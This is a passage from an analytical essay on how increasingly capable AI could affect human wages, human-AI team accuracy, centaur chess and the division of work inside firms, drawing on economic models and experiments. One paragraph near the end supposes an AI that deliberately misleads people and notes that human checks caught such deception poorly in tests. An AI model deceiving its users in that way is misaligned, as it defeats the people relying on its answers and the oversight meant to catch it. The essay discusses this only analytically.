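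In a version of Trammell and Korinek's model where technology improves only the machines, wages can keep rising even if people and AI are very good substitutes, provided they are not nearly perfect ones. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more readily buyers swap one input for another when their relative prices change, and infinite for perfect substitutes. Wages fall in the model if this elasticity is greater than 1 divided by land's share of income. Less than 5% of income now comes from natural resources, so the elasticity would have to be above 20 for wages to fall. At a resource share of 10%, it would have to be above 10.

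Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future, partly because humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose by 2% a year, it would take some 430 years to match the sunlight, but at 18% a year, the rate at which output eventually grows in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would take a little over fifty. Barnett's argument about land therefore seems much stronger for 2125 than for 2045. A wage collapse within twenty years would more probably come from a temporary shortage of factories, power stations and other equipment.

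Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) presents a model of roughly that kind, in which intelligence and physical work complement each other, so adding intelligence helps less and less when physical work can't keep up. AI takes over the intelligence tasks first, which pushes people towards physical work. In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall.

Wages could also fall without any shortage of land, because tools for people compete with robots for investment. A firm can buy a lorry for a driver or a machine that needs no driver. As the driverless machine improves, the lorry has to earn more to be worth buying, so firms buy fewer lorries and each driver produces less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if a third of the income from human-operated production goes to equipment, technology for human workers must improve more than half as fast as robots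 do to keep wages from falling. Trammell says he may be more pessimistic than Barnett for this reason.

The effect of a fixed input can be severe even if AI never learns to do everything. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed input that earns 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years instead of rising for ever, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. They expect automated research to counteract this effect but don't combine the two forces in one model, so their results don't show which would be stronger. Theory also doesn't determine the level at which wages would settle. Trammell and Korinek point out that the low final wage in Korinek and Suh's work depends on a choice of parameters that can't be estimated from data on today's economy.

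### Tabarrok's reply, and what happened to horses

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) answers Barnett, objecting first to treating AI workers as if they were extra people. A perfect substitute has to replace people at the same rate in every job. If an AI is worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and people can specialise in economics. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution just under 2.

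An elasticity of 2 would be far below the threshold of 20, and wages would rise. But the evidence for that figure comes from two groups of people, each too small to do all the work. Restrepo's model includes the unevenness that Tabarrok describes, and AI still becomes a perfect substitute at the margin once there is enough compute for every essential job. Tabarrok's claim that more AI always lets people produce more, by allowing greater specialisation, holds while AI is too scarce to do everything at once. But in the report-and-design example, AI already makes both goods, so another copy changes nothing for the person, whose four reports still buy two designs. Tabarrok also grants that people may produce more without earning more, because AI may make their products so abundant that prices fall faster than output rises.

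Tabarrok puts more weight on technology and investment. Food has become very cheap, but farmers still make a living because tractors let each of them grow much more of it. He adds that people own the AIs and will spend part of the proceeds on things other people make. He says his argument would be in doubt if fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to growth, or if people came to spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds that only AI could produce.

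The horses in his title come from the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared the prospects of human workers with those of horses. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph took over some of their work. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the usual reassurance to workers, that there will always be something useful for them to do, would have sounded just as convincing about horses a century ago.

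Any comparative advantage that horses kept was not enough to save them. Suppose that letting a horse do the light hauling freed a dollar's worth of tractor time each day, but the horse cost $1.50 a day to keep. The farmer would be better off selling it. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but that didn't solve the problem, because a horse also needed a stable and some of the farmer's time. People also need more than food, so cheap groceries would be little help to someone whose rent had risen.

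Tabarrok explains the horses' fate by saying that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at all their tasks, which made them near-perfect substitutes, and that horses couldn't use new technology. He is right about the technology, but his claim about engines fits the later years better than the early ones. Early tractors could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops, and farmers kept horses for that until more versatile machines arrived in the 1920s. So if machines at first have a much larger lead on some tasks than on others, we can't infer much about whether their lead will stay uneven.

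People also differ from horses in ways unrelated to productivity. Horses owned nothing and could not bargain over the terms of their work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stress that people can own capital, vote for a share of the proceeds, and revolt if they don't get one. These powers are good reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did, but they don't make an hour of human work worth more to a buyer. They protect wages only where people use their votes to restrict the machines.

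Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) sets a stricter test for the comparison with horses, arguing that human labour would meet the same fate only if no spending anywhere went to human labour. In its example, AI takes over 85% of the economy and people earn at least 30% of what is spent on the rest, which gives them at least 4.5% of all income. If labour's share fell to 4.5% from 60%, total wages would not fall as long as output grew more than thirteenfold, which is quite possible in such an economy. But demand for horses didn't fall to zero either, since 3 million were left in 1960. Barnett asks whether the remaining work pays enough to live on, and answering that requires estimates of output and the price of necessities as well as a lower bound on labour's share.

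### Why people don't trade with ants

A common reply to the idea that advanced AI might trade with humans is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) concludes that this reply misunderstands why we don't. Ants could do work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue to a crack in a wall, or checking whether a house's foundations are rotting. We couldn't get the same benefits by stealing from them, because the value is in their work, and we could take only dirt and crumbs.

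Grace roughly estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She guesses at a wage of $5 a day, which includes something extra to draw the ants away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at around 70 grams a day, and she estimates that the crumbs on the floor weigh less than 50 grams. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

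She thinks the deal fails because we can't tell the ants what we want or that we would reward them for it, and because they may lack the memory to keep a promise. If ants could understand even the simple message that leaving the kitchen would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. People wouldn't need to grasp all of an AI's concepts to trade with it, just as an ant wouldn't need to understand a mortgage to accept the honey.

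In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the hopeful side of this comparison, in which a superior AI might still trade with people because its own time has other uses. But Grace's ants are also attractive trading partners because they can do things people can't. She concedes that people may one day have no such abilities to offer AI, and would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. Such a deal is more an agreement on mutual restraint than an exchange of work, and it is worth making only while pushing the creature aside would cost more than paying it.

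### When hiring a person costs more than it saves

Grace shows that communication is necessary for trade, but communication also takes time, because someone has to explain the job, wait for the result and check it. The person's four reports save 2.4 minutes of AI time, worth 4 cents at a rental price of $1 an hour. Suppose the AI spends 72 seconds writing instructions, 72 seconds checking the reports and 36 seconds correcting them, for a total of three minutes, or 5 cents. The AI side would then lose a cent even if the person worked for free, so the person would have to pay to get the work.

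Scarce compute doesn't make this trade worthwhile. If an AI hour cost $1,000, the reports would save $40 of AI time, but briefing and checking would use $50 of it. Noah Smith's hope that high rents on compute will keep human wages high applies only to work that takes the AI less time to arrange than to do.

Repetition is a better remedy. If the same instructions serve for a hundred hours of work and the AI checks one report in four, the sums come out differently:

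| Cents for each hour of human work | A single hour | A hundred similar hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI time saved | 4 | 4 |
| Writing instructions | 2 | 0.02 |
| Checking | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correcting | 1 | 1 |
| Most the client could pay the person | −1 | 2.48 |

The person now has a job again, but it pays at most 2.5 cents an hour. How far checking costs can fall depends on the work. A client can confirm that a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys, but confirming that a report has left out nothing important may mean doing the research again. When a full check takes as long as the work itself, it is never worth hiring someone whose work needs one. Clients could do fewer checks on someone they trust because of a record of reliable work, and the few cents this saves may decide whether the trade happens.

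Waiting for a person to do the work can cost more than either. The AI could write the four reports in 2.4 minutes, while the person takes an hour. The delay is harmless if nobody needs the reports before tomorrow, but if a factory stands idle until they arrive, it may cost thousands of times what they are worth. Human work would then survive best in jobs that aren't urgent or that can be done in parallel with other work.

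The same arithmetic applies to joint work. Economic Forces observes that a human-AI pair that produces only slightly more than the AI alone doesn't justify the human's wage. The extra output must also cover the cost of coordinating the pair before any of it can go to paying the person.

People whom AI has no reason to hire could still trade with one another. A baker and a plumber may both be slow by an AI's standards, but they could still buy from each other and live much as people do now. The baker would need land and energy, however, so Barnett's problem applies here too. If data centres can pay more for both, the bakery closes even though people still want its bread.

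## Whether a weaker human improves a team's answers

In much of today's work with AI, the person checks the AI's answer. For example, a doctor looks at a scan that a program has already read, or an analyst adjusts a forecast. A team has synergy if it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Many studies compare the team only with the human alone. This is reasonable where the law requires a person to decide, but it can't show whether the person improves on the AI.

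A less accurate human can still improve a team's answers, because a machine that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate in every case. A doctor who makes more mistakes than a diagnostic program may still recognise a rare disease that the program misses, having seen it during a year working abroad.

### Overruling a better partner

Suppose an AI and a person answer the same questions separately, with these results:

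| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 68% | 27% |
| AI wrong | 2% | 3% |

The AI is right in 95% of cases and the person in 70%. In 2% of cases the AI is wrong and the person is right, so a team that always chose the right answer when either partner had it would score 97%.

However, nobody labels those cases in advance, so the person sees only that the two answers differ. Suppose the person overrules the AI in half of the cases where only the person is right, which adds 1 point, and in 5% of the cases where only the AI is right. The latter make up 27% of all cases, so overruling the AI in 5% of them subtracts 1.35 points. The team ends up at 94.65%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The other two boxes of the table don't affect the result, because there is nothing to overrule when both are right, and swapping one wrong answer for another changes nothing.

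If *h* is the share of helpful opportunities the person takes and *f* the share of the AI's good answers they spoil, the change in accuracy is

2*h* − 27*f*

This is positive only when *h* is more than 13.5 times *f*. The person in the example has a ratio of 10, which is too low. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the AI is right in 27 of 29 cases, so the person needs very good evidence that this case is an exception. A feeling of certainty is enough only if it comes far more often when the person is right than when they are wrong.

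The person can guarantee 95% accuracy by never overruling the AI. A weaker partner's presence alone therefore does not reduce accuracy, but a partner who never disagrees with the AI does not improve it either.

If the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, the person would be right in 70% of the AI's errors, or 3.5% of all cases, rather than the 2% in this example. Partners tend to fail on the same hard questions, which shrinks the possible gain and makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. If a doctor and a program misread the same shadow on a scan, the doctor may take the program's answer as an independent second opinion. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study this mistake, known as correlation neglect, in a model of a person who has private information and may combine it badly with an AI's recommendation.

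Two partners who talk to each other might also solve some of the 3% that both got wrong. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this gain from the gain of choosing between two existing answers. In its example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The person could therefore correct 8 of the AI's 13 errors. Working together, they use the person's right answer in 3 of those 8 cases and solve 3 of the 5 that both got wrong, but they also get 2 wrong that the AI had right. The team makes 9 errors, a gain of 4 over the AI alone out of a possible 13.

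Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between the partners' errors to two sources. One partner may know something the other doesn't, or the two may process the same information differently. They tested the first source with house prices. An AI estimated each price from a table of data, and participants saw its estimate and a photograph of the house that wasn't available to the AI. The second experiment used image classification, with AI models whose strengths differed from people's to varying degrees. In both experiments, the teams did better than either partner alone.

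### What experiments have found

Such successes were unusual in the early research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

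The result depended heavily on who that was. Where people were better than the AI, the teams beat both partners by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, they fell 0.54 short of it. The contrast appears within a single set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
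|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If teams averaged their members' answers, they could never beat both members, so the bird result needs another explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, an idea Thomas Malone repeats in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments didn't measure that judgement separately, but it would explain how a team could beat both members. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. When the AI is the stronger partner, this gives the weaker partner the hardest job, deciding whose answer to use.

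The reviews also show why the possible gain can be misleading. If the errors were independent, people were right and the AI was wrong on roughly 15% of all reviews. But people's 55% accuracy was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between "fake" and "genuine". Most of those 15 points would therefore be luck, and even careful participants could not have known which of their guesses were the lucky ones.

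Teams did somewhat better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, than when it was to choose among options. On creative tasks, they beat the better partner working alone by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think people may supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. If so, the gain depends on people having better ideas than the AI, which they would no longer have if machines outperformed them on all cognitive tasks.

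These experiments predate today's models, and the tasks are those researchers found convenient to study. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where a team might be most useful. Only three of the experiments decided in advance which parts of the work the person would do and which the AI would do. Those three showed a small average gain, again too uncertain to rely on.

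### A wider test in 2026

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on more varied questions. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual research, long documents and the detection of deception. The model answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer counted as the AI's. More than 420 people recruited online also took part, with at least three answering each question. The researchers then tried rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the human majority's, based on how confident each side was. They left out one source on which the AI scored 98.3%, tuned the rules on two-fifths of the remaining questions, and tested them on the other 952.

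The AI alone got 68.9% right and the human majority 49.9%. The best rule for combining their answers got 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised the score to nearly 78%.

These figures should have favoured the team far more than those in the worked example. They imply that only the AI was right on about 28% of questions, roughly three times the 8.9% on which only the human was right. Overruling the AI would have improved the team's accuracy if the rules had been a little more than three times as likely to do so when only the human was right as when only the AI was right. In the worked example, the required ratio was 13.5. The rules still gained almost nothing, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.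 On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In practice, the rules used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly but only 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, and the smaller gain may be chance. So the help mainly led people to agree with the AI, when the team needed them to notice its mistakes.

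In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with factual searches and long texts. It failed completely with deception, because the AI split up the topic of the conversation and left out the question people needed to see to correct its errors. They were asked about gardening advice, for instance, but never whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

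The 0.4-point gain is not a reliable measure of human usefulness. The study was far too small to distinguish such a gain from zero. Its participants were lay people, and specialists would surely have corrected more of the science answers. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a stronger one would have left fewer errors to correct. The 19-point gap between the partners may be the study's most useful feature for understanding cooperation with an AI that outperforms humans on every task, since experts could one day be as far behind an AI as these participants were.

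### Whether people can learn when to disagree

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people little chance to become good partners. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical experiment, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

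Teams with feedback did better than the stronger partner by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and teams without it did worse by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explains its answers | Results | Team compared with the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

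This makes sense if explanations help only people who have learned which ones to believe. But the positive figure is uncertain, since it comes from 24 results and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to +0.48. Berger and colleagues also point out that none of the experiments varied feedback alone, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

In three studies with data on individual cases, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. In the worked example, this would reduce *f*, the share of good AI answers that the person spoils, and bring the team up towards 95%. To get beyond 95%, the person must also learn where the AI goes wrong, which is possible only if its errors follow a pattern. But if a person can learn the pattern from feedback, developers can probably use the same feedback to correct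 the AI, so human learning may help most before the next model arrives.

### Pooling answers instead of overruling

A person's answer can be useful even if the person is a poor judge of when to insist on it. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgements independently and combine them statistically. For example, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians on average, yet people often knew the diagnosis when the AI failed. Groups with several people and several AI models were the most reliable.

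People who are each less accurate than an AI can still improve a team's answers through a simple vote. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, four people are each right 70% of the time, and all five err independently. The team uses the AI's answer unless all four people disagree with it. When the AI is wrong, all four people are right 24% of the time, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the team's accuracy. When the AI is right, all four are wrong 0.8% of the time, which subtracts just under 0.8 points. The team is therefore about 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. With three people, the same rule would make the team less accurate than the AI alone.

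The gain is real, but it takes four people's work on every question to correct fewer than one answer in 200. It disappears if the four tend to make the same mistakes, as people with the same training often do. Firms that value diverse skills also rely on people having different weaknesses. But the calculation doesn't depend on the extra voters being human, and a second AI model with different weaknesses could replace them at lower cost.

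### What happened in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov launched Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. León, Spain, hosted such events for leading players until 2002. From 2005 to 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments let teams use any combination of people and chess programs, or engines. Kasparov concluded from the first of them that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

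The best evidence on those teams is less decisive than their reputation. They were clearly competitive with engines, but whether they were better depends on the measure. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later engine to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the later engine's preferred move. On the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the engines, largely because of a set of engine matches played with longer thinking times.

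In chess, human help remained useful for longer in slower games. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen judged that around 2008 the best human-engine teams were stronger than engines alone in games with 90 minutes a side. By 2013, some players doubted that people still added anything at that speed. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time. Cowen's evidence for the change was largely a discussion on a chess forum, so the date is approximate.

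Cowen also said a person could still steer the engine's search, manage its time, prepare an opening trap, or notice where two engines disagreed and make them look more closely. He expected people to keep the last of these roles longest, although they would find it harder to know which engine to trust as both approached perfection. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that engines built on different principles still disagree, so choosing between them is useful again, but a program now makes the choice.

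### Correspondence chess

People had the best chance of remaining useful in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines, and the players decide what to do with the advice. The results of its last three world championship finals leave little sign of a human contribution:

| Final | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
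| 32nd | 119 of 136 | 17, of which one player lost 13 |
| 33rd, ended August 2025 | 126 of 136 | 10, all after one player's death |
| 34th, in August 2026 | Every finished game | None, with 54% of games finished |

Ten players shared the 33rd title after each drew every game except the one against Alexander Dronov, a former champion who died during the event (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The figures for the unfinished final come from the following year's report (Tani, 2026). Most games outside the finals are also drawn. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, puts the draw rate at about 95% for games between top-rated players and names powerful engines as a main cause. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts it at around 98% for many tournaments.

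Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, believes that people still matter. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) argues that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. His best example is a bishop move against the Russian champion Evgeny Lobanov. Engines rejected it because it seemed to lose a piece, but when Edwards had them analyze the position several moves further on, they evaluated it as winning. This is an example of the 2%, because Edwards knew which rejected idea deserved another look and the engine could confirm it.

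But that game began in 2017, and the other two wins Edwards presents as models come from events that began in 2014 and 2016. His two wins in the final are weaker evidence. A participant in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a LessWrong forum discussion, says that one opponent entered the wrong move and the other withdrew from the tournament. The discussion also quotes Edwards on a drawn game from the final in which he spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a single pawn, a plan he thought no computer would find.

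Other players have noticed that spotting an engine's mistake may no longer be enough. Jacques Ress, an international master of correspondence chess, writes in *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?* that a good player can tell when an engine's evaluation is wrong without being able to find a better move. In Chess for All Ages' *Correspondence Chess in the 2020s* (2021), a player who continues in order to learn dismisses the results as mechanical.

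None of this proves that people add nothing. Two teams that play almost perfectly will draw whether their human members help or only enter moves, so a draw rate near 100% hides any small human contribution. The finals also match teams against other teams, so measuring the human contribution would require entering the same engine on the same hardware without a person. Participants in the LessWrong discussion proposed such a match but could not point to one. The test could be more informative in a newer kind of tournament that starts from deliberately unbalanced positions. Players describe one in *ICCF tries to value draws*, and one of them expects hardly any draws.

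It is therefore fairly certain that people stopped helping engines in very fast chess before 2013, and likely that they stopped helping in 90-minute games around that time or soon after. In correspondence chess, their help is now too small to show up in top-level results, but nobody has established whether it has reached zero.

### If the AI were better at everything

Even if an AI outperformed people at every task, the 2% wouldn't automatically fall to zero. An AI could be better than every person at diagnosis and still miss a case that some doctor would catch. But the gain from correcting an AI can't exceed its error rate, and overruling it gets riskier as that rate falls. The table assumes that the person is 70% accurate and knows the answer to two-fifths of the questions the AI gets wrong, however accurate the AI is. The last column shows how often a person who catches half of the errors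 they could correct can replace a right answer with a wrong one before the team does worse than the AI alone.

| AI accuracy | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Most good answers the person can spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 18% | 22% |
| 95% | 2% | 27% | 3.7% |
| 99.5% | 0.2% | 29.7% | 0.3% |

In the last row, a person who wrongly overruled the AI once in 200 opportunities would do more harm than good. The two-fifths assumption is also generous, because a very good system's remaining errors may be the ones that nobody can catch.

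These figures count all errors equally. If the AI's correctable errors do more harm than the person's mistaken interventions, a human check can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. In the original example, the check is worthwhile if correcting an error matters 1.35 times as much as spoiling a correct answer. A check might be especially valuable against an AI that deliberately misleads people, since other AI systems could share its blind spots. However, the evidence that people would catch the deception is weak. In the three deception tests by Xu and colleagues, the human majority did better than the AI once, by a single question out of 60, and worse twice.

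Deciding whose answer to use is itself a cognitive task, so a superior AI would do that better too. It could ask for a person's opinion where its own record was weak and ignore it elsewhere. This would remove most of the calculated harm, because the weaker partner would no longer make the final decision. Consulting the person would be useful only when their answer justified the time it took to get. The person would also compete with other AI models, as humans did in the choice between chess engines.

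Knowing something the AI doesn't is a more durable advantage than reasoning differently. In the house-price experiment, people had a photograph that the AI lacked, and a more intelligent AI still would not have known what was in it. Patients know where it hurts before any doctor does. But the AI needs such a fact only once, and cameras, sensors and shared records can often supply it without a person. A current model could look at the photograph itself. People are harder to replace as a source of information about what they want. A program that designs houses better than any human architect would still have to ask a family whether they would give up the garden for a larger kitchen, or guess from what it knows about them.

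## What becomes of people inside firms

Most jobs involve more than accepting or correcting a single answer. Building a house or running a clinic takes hundreds of steps, and a firm has to decide who does each one. A person who can't improve an AI's answer to any one question may still be worth employing if the work as a whole goes better with them. But a firm may also give a step to AI even when a person does it better, because AI already does the steps before and after it.

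### When one bad step spoils the product

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In its simplest version, the chance of a good result equals the chances of getting each step right, multiplied together.

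Suppose a product has ten steps and is worth $1,000 if all of them go right, and nothing otherwise. If people get each step right 90% of the time, 35% of the products are good, and the average one is worth $349. If machines then take over nine of the steps and get each right 99% of the time, the average product is worth $822. The remaining person's care also becomes more valuable. Raising their reliability from 90% to 95% would have added $19 to the average product's value when people did every step, and now adds $46.

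Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's limited time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which they call the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who no longer has to arrange meetings and can prepare for a difficult negotiation instead. If the extra time makes the person in the ten-step example 97% reliable, the average product is worth $886. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because it raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how much work people will lose.

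All of this depends on people still having a step to do. Suppose AI learns the tenth step too and is 99% reliable at it. A product made entirely by AI is then worth $904 on average, $18 more than one where a person does the last step. The firm would keep the person only if the compute for that step cost at least $18 more than their wage.

The multiplication that made the last human step so valuable now puts the person at a disadvantage, because a firm loses the most from a less reliable partner when its other steps are nearly flawless. When the other nine steps were only 90% reliable, choosing the 97% reliable person over a 99% reliable machine would have cost less than $8. Kremer's model similarly implies that people who make few mistakes end up working together, because a careful worker is worth most where everyone else is careful too.

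A worker's bargaining position may weaken even before the firm replaces them with a machine. Gans warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to employing them improves. If only one person can finish a $1,000 product, they can ask for a good part of its value, but only until the firm could replace them.

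Firms may also give AI a step of a job before it does that step better than people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring ones as an unbroken chain. It shows that the cheapest chain can include a step at which people have the advantage. For example, a person's work on the middle step of three might be worth $3 more than the AI's, but if briefing the person and handing the result back costs $5, the firm saves money by leaving all three to the AI. The paper finds a similar pattern in existing automation, where AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the ones next to it.

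### A team better than any of its members

So far, the firm has only divided up a fixed list of steps. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models competition among firms of any size and composition, including firms with no people. It distinguishes competence, which determines how much a firm produces per worker at a given size, from coordination, the ability to maintain that productivity as the firm grows. In larger firms, people spend more time in meetings and details get lost as work changes hands.

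Their example is an economy of 14 people whose work requires both coding and writing:

| | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writers | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, 2/(1/*c* + 1/*w*), where *c* is coding and *w* is writing. The weaker skill pulls this figure down, so a coder or writer working alone, with a 9 in one skill and a 1 in the other, has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and so has a competence of 5, even though no member has improved at either task. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

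Output per worker at first rises with the size of the firm, because people can divide the work more finely, and then falls as coordination gets harder. With average coordination *k*, it peaks at

1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1

workers. The best size is 6 when *k* is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1 there is no peak, and a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

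Two balanced teams of six produce 13.8 units per person, compared with 3.6 for a specialist working alone. The coordinators are the worst in the economy at both tasks, but they make a slightly larger team worthwhile. Wages are measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy of an AI. A coordinator would earn 0.70 alone but earns 2.41 in a team, while the coders and writers earn 4.15. People who stay out of production get an outside option worth 0.25.

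### Four kinds of AI

Firms can now also run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 each. They sell in two markets. In the large one, buyers would take everything that 14 people could make at a price of 0.30. In the small one, demand stops at 200 units. Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI:

| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage | People in work |
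|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Threshold of superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

"Minimal AGI" means an AI that matches the average person working alone, a much less demanding standard than doing all paid cognitive work. A balanced human team is still about three times as competent as the AI. Everyone stays employed, but the AI copies add so much output that the price in the large market falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and wages fall with it.

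Part of this fall comes from the choice of unit. A specialist's wage buys 14.4 units of the firms' output under minimal AGI, up from 13.8 before AI, while a coordinator's buys 6.4, down from 8.0. Specialists therefore lose only relative to compute and other things AI has not made cheaper, while coordinators are worse off by either measure.

A supercompetent AI is better than any specialist at both coding and writing but no better at working in large teams. Coordinators now move into AI teams and earn 0.48, more than the specialists. Only about 0.08 of that comes from their own coding and writing, and the rest comes from making the AI copies around them more productive.

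Supercooperative AI has modest task skills but coordination above 1, so the cost of each unit keeps falling as the firm grows, and a single giant AI firm takes over the large market. People still have work in the small market, where no firm can grow big enough to benefit fully from scale. About one of the two coordinators loses their job because the AI now does the coordinating.

At the threshold of superintelligence, the AI is better than everyone at everything, but all twelve specialists still have jobs in the small market. An AI copy makes about 51 units there and costs 1, while a person in a balanced team makes 13.8. Matching that person's output with AI would cost 0.27, which sets their wage just as the cost of compute set the report writer's. That wage is just above the 0.25 they could get elsewhere. A coordinator would add only about 0.17 to a human team, which is less than 0.25, so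 both coordinators are out of work and the 0.25 in the table is their outside option.

Imas and colleagues stress that this describes outcomes around the threshold, and that they do not consider what happens to human employment as superintelligence improves further. Their formula suggests that small changes could end the specialists' jobs. If the AI's task skills rose from 12 to 14, with nothing else changed, a copy would make about 58 units and a specialist's work would be worth 0.24, so the specialists would do better to stop working. They would also lose their jobs if AI copies became a tenth cheaper and the specialists' outside option stayed the same.

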